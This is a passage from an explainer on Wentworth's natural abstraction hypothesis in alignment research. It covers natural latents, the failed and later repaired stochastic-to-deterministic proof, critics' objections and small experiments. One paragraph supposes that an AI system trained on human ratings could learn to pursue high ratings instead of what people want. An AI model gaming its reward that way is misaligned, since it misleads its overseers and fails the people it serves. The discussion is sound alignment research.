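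A natural latent also may not exist for a given pair of parts, and even if one does, the theorem doesn't prove that minds will use it. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that they will, which they present as intuitions. A mind with limited capacity has a reason to prefer the smallest variable that links two things. It also has a reason to track information that many observations share if it can't rely on any single one.

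### The $500 problem

The redundancy condition in the 2025 paper requires each part to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell had also studied a looser version, the *stochastic* natural latent, where once you know one part, you learn nothing more about the latent from the other, but you may still be uncertain about it. Suppose your mirror fogs up below a certain temperature and you get goose pimples below the same temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the exact temperature. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. Whether it is below the threshold is a *deterministic* one, since you can read it from either the mirror or your skin.

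Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, while deterministic ones come with the guarantee of translation. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is almost as good. That August they announced that they had proved it themselves, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".)

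The proof was wrong. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through it, hoping to improve it, and found a fatal flaw in one step, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they found cases in which that step could make the errors arbitrarily large. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. The theorem about Alice and Bob was unaffected because its proof doesn't use this result.

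Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In their computer searches over small examples, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof for two variables, produced with the help of AI models and verified with the proof checker Lean. It shows that for any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one with at most 1,771 times the total error. Others soon reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to any number of variables.

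The conjecture is therefore true, but the guarantee is still too weak to be very useful. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees only that there is a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information a yes-or-no concept can carry. Lorell expects the true factor to be around 2, which would lower the bound to 0.02 bits.

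## How have Wentworth and critics judged the progress?

In 2020, readers of *Public Static* mostly asked about details, such as whether "noise" is the right word for what a brick wall does to light. Tougher criticism came after Wentworth turned his definition into a hypothesis about many kinds of minds and began saying that parts of it were nearly proven. Much of that criticism is in Chan and colleagues' March 2023 review. Natural latents have since resolved their complaint about infinite distances, but several other problems remain.

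### Who chooses the variables?

All of Wentworth's definitions start with a system that someone has already divided into variables, and the division affects the result, as the critics' two-particle example showed.

Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, so it makes sense to describe the world patch by patch. A variable that mixed the states of five distant patches would be a strange choice, and an animal's senses don't normally deliver such mixtures. Within a single patch, you can describe the contents however you like, because the choice of description doesn't change how much information the patch shares with others.

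One of the critics was only partly persuaded. Physicists do describe large collections of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and these variables depend on all the particles. Small local changes of description can also add up to a large one. If you take a long row of particles and add to each one's position the position of the next, each new variable involves only two neighbours. But if you repeat the step a hundred times, a single variable can depend on 101 particles. A theory that allows local changes therefore also has to limit their number.

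Wentworth's answer is still a good reason to expect creatures with ordinary senses to start from similar variables. A reader who studies how quantum wavefunctions split into branches said that definitions in that field have the same problem, and several researchers there also use location in space to solve it. But so far, locality is an assumption people add to the theorems.

### Information that nobody can extract

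The theorems measure how much information one thing carries about another, but not how hard it is to extract that information. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a way of scrambling data that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the original information but is useless to anyone who needs the original. A reader had raised much the same worry about encrypted summaries in 2019.

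This matters because the hypothesis is supposed to help people recognize an AI system's concepts. For example, the theorem about Alice and Bob would still hold if working out her concept from his took longer than the age of the universe.

In 2022, Wentworth hoped that maximum-entropy distributions would give the information a fairly simple form, but his proof failed. He agreed with the critics in 2023 and said that encoding had been his main focus over the previous month. Almost three years later, in his 2025 update, he still listed it as an open problem, writing that natural latents explain a lot about which information a mind needs but much less about how to represent it.

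### Do different minds have to agree?

Chan and colleagues also pointed out that no theorem showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, or even that abstractions are separate from one another. The hypothesis allows one mind to track a gear's speed and another its temperature, since minds can use different parts of a common set. But a third mind could track the speed plus twice the temperature, a fourth the speed plus 2.1 times the temperature, and so on. Wentworth expects minds not to vary in this way, but at the time his mathematics only described all the redundant information together, without dividing it into concepts.

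Natural latents have helped somewhat. In the 2025 update, Wentworth explains that you can break a summary into components by checking which of them are natural latents for different parts of a system, such as the separate wires in a circuit. The theorem about Alice and Bob also shows when two minds can translate each other's concepts, but it doesn't show that learning will produce such concepts.

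In his 2023 plan, Wentworth described a "grand theorem" that would fill this gap. Separate lines of research would establish which structures in the world are natural abstractions and which structures inside a trained network represent things. The theorem would then prove that the two tend to match. Researchers would know where to look for a concept, instead of guessing that it is a single neuron or a direction in the network's activity.

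By the end of 2025, he considered the research on networks much less advanced than the research on the world. He thinks it will probably need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. One commenter objected that the basic version of that theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting, whereas real training moves in small steps. Small steps will practically never find a solution with 1,000 parts that is useless until all are in place, but if the parts are useful in small groups, training can find them one group at a time. A proof of convergence may therefore have to account for how minds learn a concept, as well as how useful the concept is once learned.

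### Do abstractions depend on what you want?

Martín Soto raised another objection in a published conversation with Wentworth. An observer's senses can distinguish only some states of a gas from others. Pressure, volume and temperature are a good summary because they keep nearly everything those senses can detect, so an observer with different senses might need a different summary. Wentworth usually answers that collisions between molecules leave no other useful information for any observer. This answer works well for gases, but it is less clear that it works for chairs or friendships.

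*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay from November 2024, extends the objection to goals. It describes a game in which a player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid and switches pixels between black and white. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white rim around a black square. Both see the same grid and have the same limited memory. The essay predicts that the first player will learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while the second will learn "rim" and "middle". If minds need the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals before they share concepts, the hypothesis has little content.

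Wentworth replied that minds do need similar surroundings, but not similar senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He said that finding minds with different goals that fail to converge would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis, as long as the goals reward fairly general abilities and the minds acquire them. Narrower minds may use only some of the natural abstractions.

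This makes the hypothesis easier to test, since a player of the pixel game clearly doesn't qualify. But a supporter can still say that any two minds that disagree aren't general enough, unless someone has specified in advance how general a mind must be.

The concepts that matter most for alignment may be the ones an AI system is least likely to share with humans. A commenter on the 2025 update suggested that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans but less so for an AI system with a different kind of mind. Human values could then be hard to find in the AI system's description of the world, even if trees and windows are easy to find.

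### What neural networks show

The direct evidence on convergence from neural networks is mixed. In their survey of earlier work, Chan and colleagues report that image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But Li and colleagues found in 2015 that some features appear in one network and not in another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks with the same design, trained on a simple algebra task with the same data in the same order, could still learn different representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues, however, argues that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. An essay from February 2026 objects that such convergence wouldn't necessarily make alignment easier, partly because even in the textbook case of heat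 and molecules, the observer has to choose which microscopic states to group together.

Wentworth doesn't think convergence is enough for alignment either. In the 2023 plan, he expected AI systems to learn roughly human concepts, but gave only about a 10% chance that simply rewarding good behaviour would then produce an aligned system. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so a system could learn to pursue high ratings instead of what people want. He would rather find a suitable concept inside the system and redirect the system's planning towards that concept.

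Commenters disagreed about whether that is possible. One argued that a person's values are scattered across habits, principles and relationships, so there is no single place to write in a new goal. Another replied that people can plan for a goal they don't have about as well as for their own, which suggests that planning and goals are at least partly separable.

### Forecasts and results

Wentworth announced his project in April 2021 in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. Researchers could use it to check whether different networks, and people, had learned the same abstractions. According to Chan and colleagues, in April, September and December of that year he seemed optimistic about running experiments soon.

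By 2022, Wentworth thought the core theory was "80% nailed down" and the main remaining task was to make it work in practice. Chan and colleagues disagreed because they counted encoding and finite distances as part of the core, and both were still unsolved. Wentworth needed a new definition to handle finite distances, which suggests the critics' estimate was closer.

The experiments were small. Wentworth and another researcher tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, but this "basically did not work". Wentworth also tried to find out what a network that recognizes handwritten digits had learned, by calculating which small changes to its training images would affect it most. A handful of images that the network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated the results.

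He had more success with a small network that generates digits. He calculated how changes to the network's input affected different parts of the picture, and said the method worked quite well. But he described this as rough testing, and it didn't check predictions he had carefully derived from the theory.

In his report for 2022, Wentworth wrote that theory was moving faster than he had expected and practice slightly slower. He added that this pattern can be a warning that a theory is losing touch with reality, though he wasn't yet very worried.

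The most ambitious attempt was an image editor. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build one that worked by changing natural latents inside an existing image generator. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head without changing anything else. They tried the quickest method at every step, hoping that even a failure would teach them something. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". He later said it had succeeded about as well as the digit experiment, but that this time they had set a higher bar. Several weeks of work on fluids in 2024 also produced nothing notable.

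His expectations for the field fell too. In 2021, he gave his plan a better than even chance of working before advanced AI killed everyone. At the end of 2024, he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, mainly because he had given up hope that alignment researchers would soon agree on a common approach. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. He thought this was plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

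He also guessed that the excitement about new reasoning models was overblown and that another AI winter was likely within a year or so. No winter came, and by August 2026 AI models were helping Lorell prove the conjecture that the two of them had failed to prove.

The 2025 update calls natural latents a "major foothold" and the search for the next one "wide open". Besides encoding, Wentworth wants to know how to find the laws that connect high-level variables. For example, natural latents may identify pressure and temperature as the right variables for a gas, but they don't supply the gas law. He also doesn't know how to fill in realistic details efficiently from a high-level summary.

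### Is informal work good enough?

Chan and colleagues complained that Wentworth was too imprecise, ran too few experiments and engaged too little with existing research. A vague claim is hard to refute because a critic has to disprove every possible reading of it. Wentworth had written that he would mostly ignore some technical subtleties and hope that a mathematician would sort them out later. The critics noted that the Telephone Theorem had been public for about a year and a half before they wrote out the first full formal proof.

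Wentworth replied that formal detail helps only once you have the right formal setting. He was trying to find the right ideas quickly, and he thought academia rewards work that is easy to defend more than work that finds the truth. He likewise ran experiments only when they would help him decide what was true.

Wentworth has a point about the early theorems, because polishing proofs about infinite distances would have done little to solve the finite case. But the $500 problem supports the critics, because outsiders could find the step that failed once Wentworth and Lorell had published a detailed proof.

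Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of alignment, published a harsher review later in March 2023. He had hoped for a theory of this kind, and he questioned Wentworth while they traveled together for about 36 hours. He concluded that Wentworth had good intuitions but that his technical ideas were "oversold and underwhelming". Soares mainly examined the 2022 resampling theorem. He objected that it requires infinitely many variables, while the world contains only finitely many windows, for example. Natural latents avoid this problem.

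His other doubt still applies. He suspected that there are a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals determine which ones it notices. But one commenter who regularly asked Wentworth about his progress did not feel misled, and said that Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative.

One of the three people who wrote the longer critique later said that its objections still held, but wished they had stated more clearly that Wentworth was "wildly more optimistic" than they were. The same writer also thought people were discussing natural abstractions less. Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored new researchers at MATS, a training programme, and other kinds of safety research had attracted attention. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people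 work on natural abstractions full time.

One reader of the 2025 update thought that Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory that was probably too simple to be useful, and recommended studying particular words and concepts in detail first. A second reader agreed, and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. The second reader guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts. The first strongly disagreed with a figure that high and ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment. The second also thought that he was very likely in the top ten for understanding alignment.
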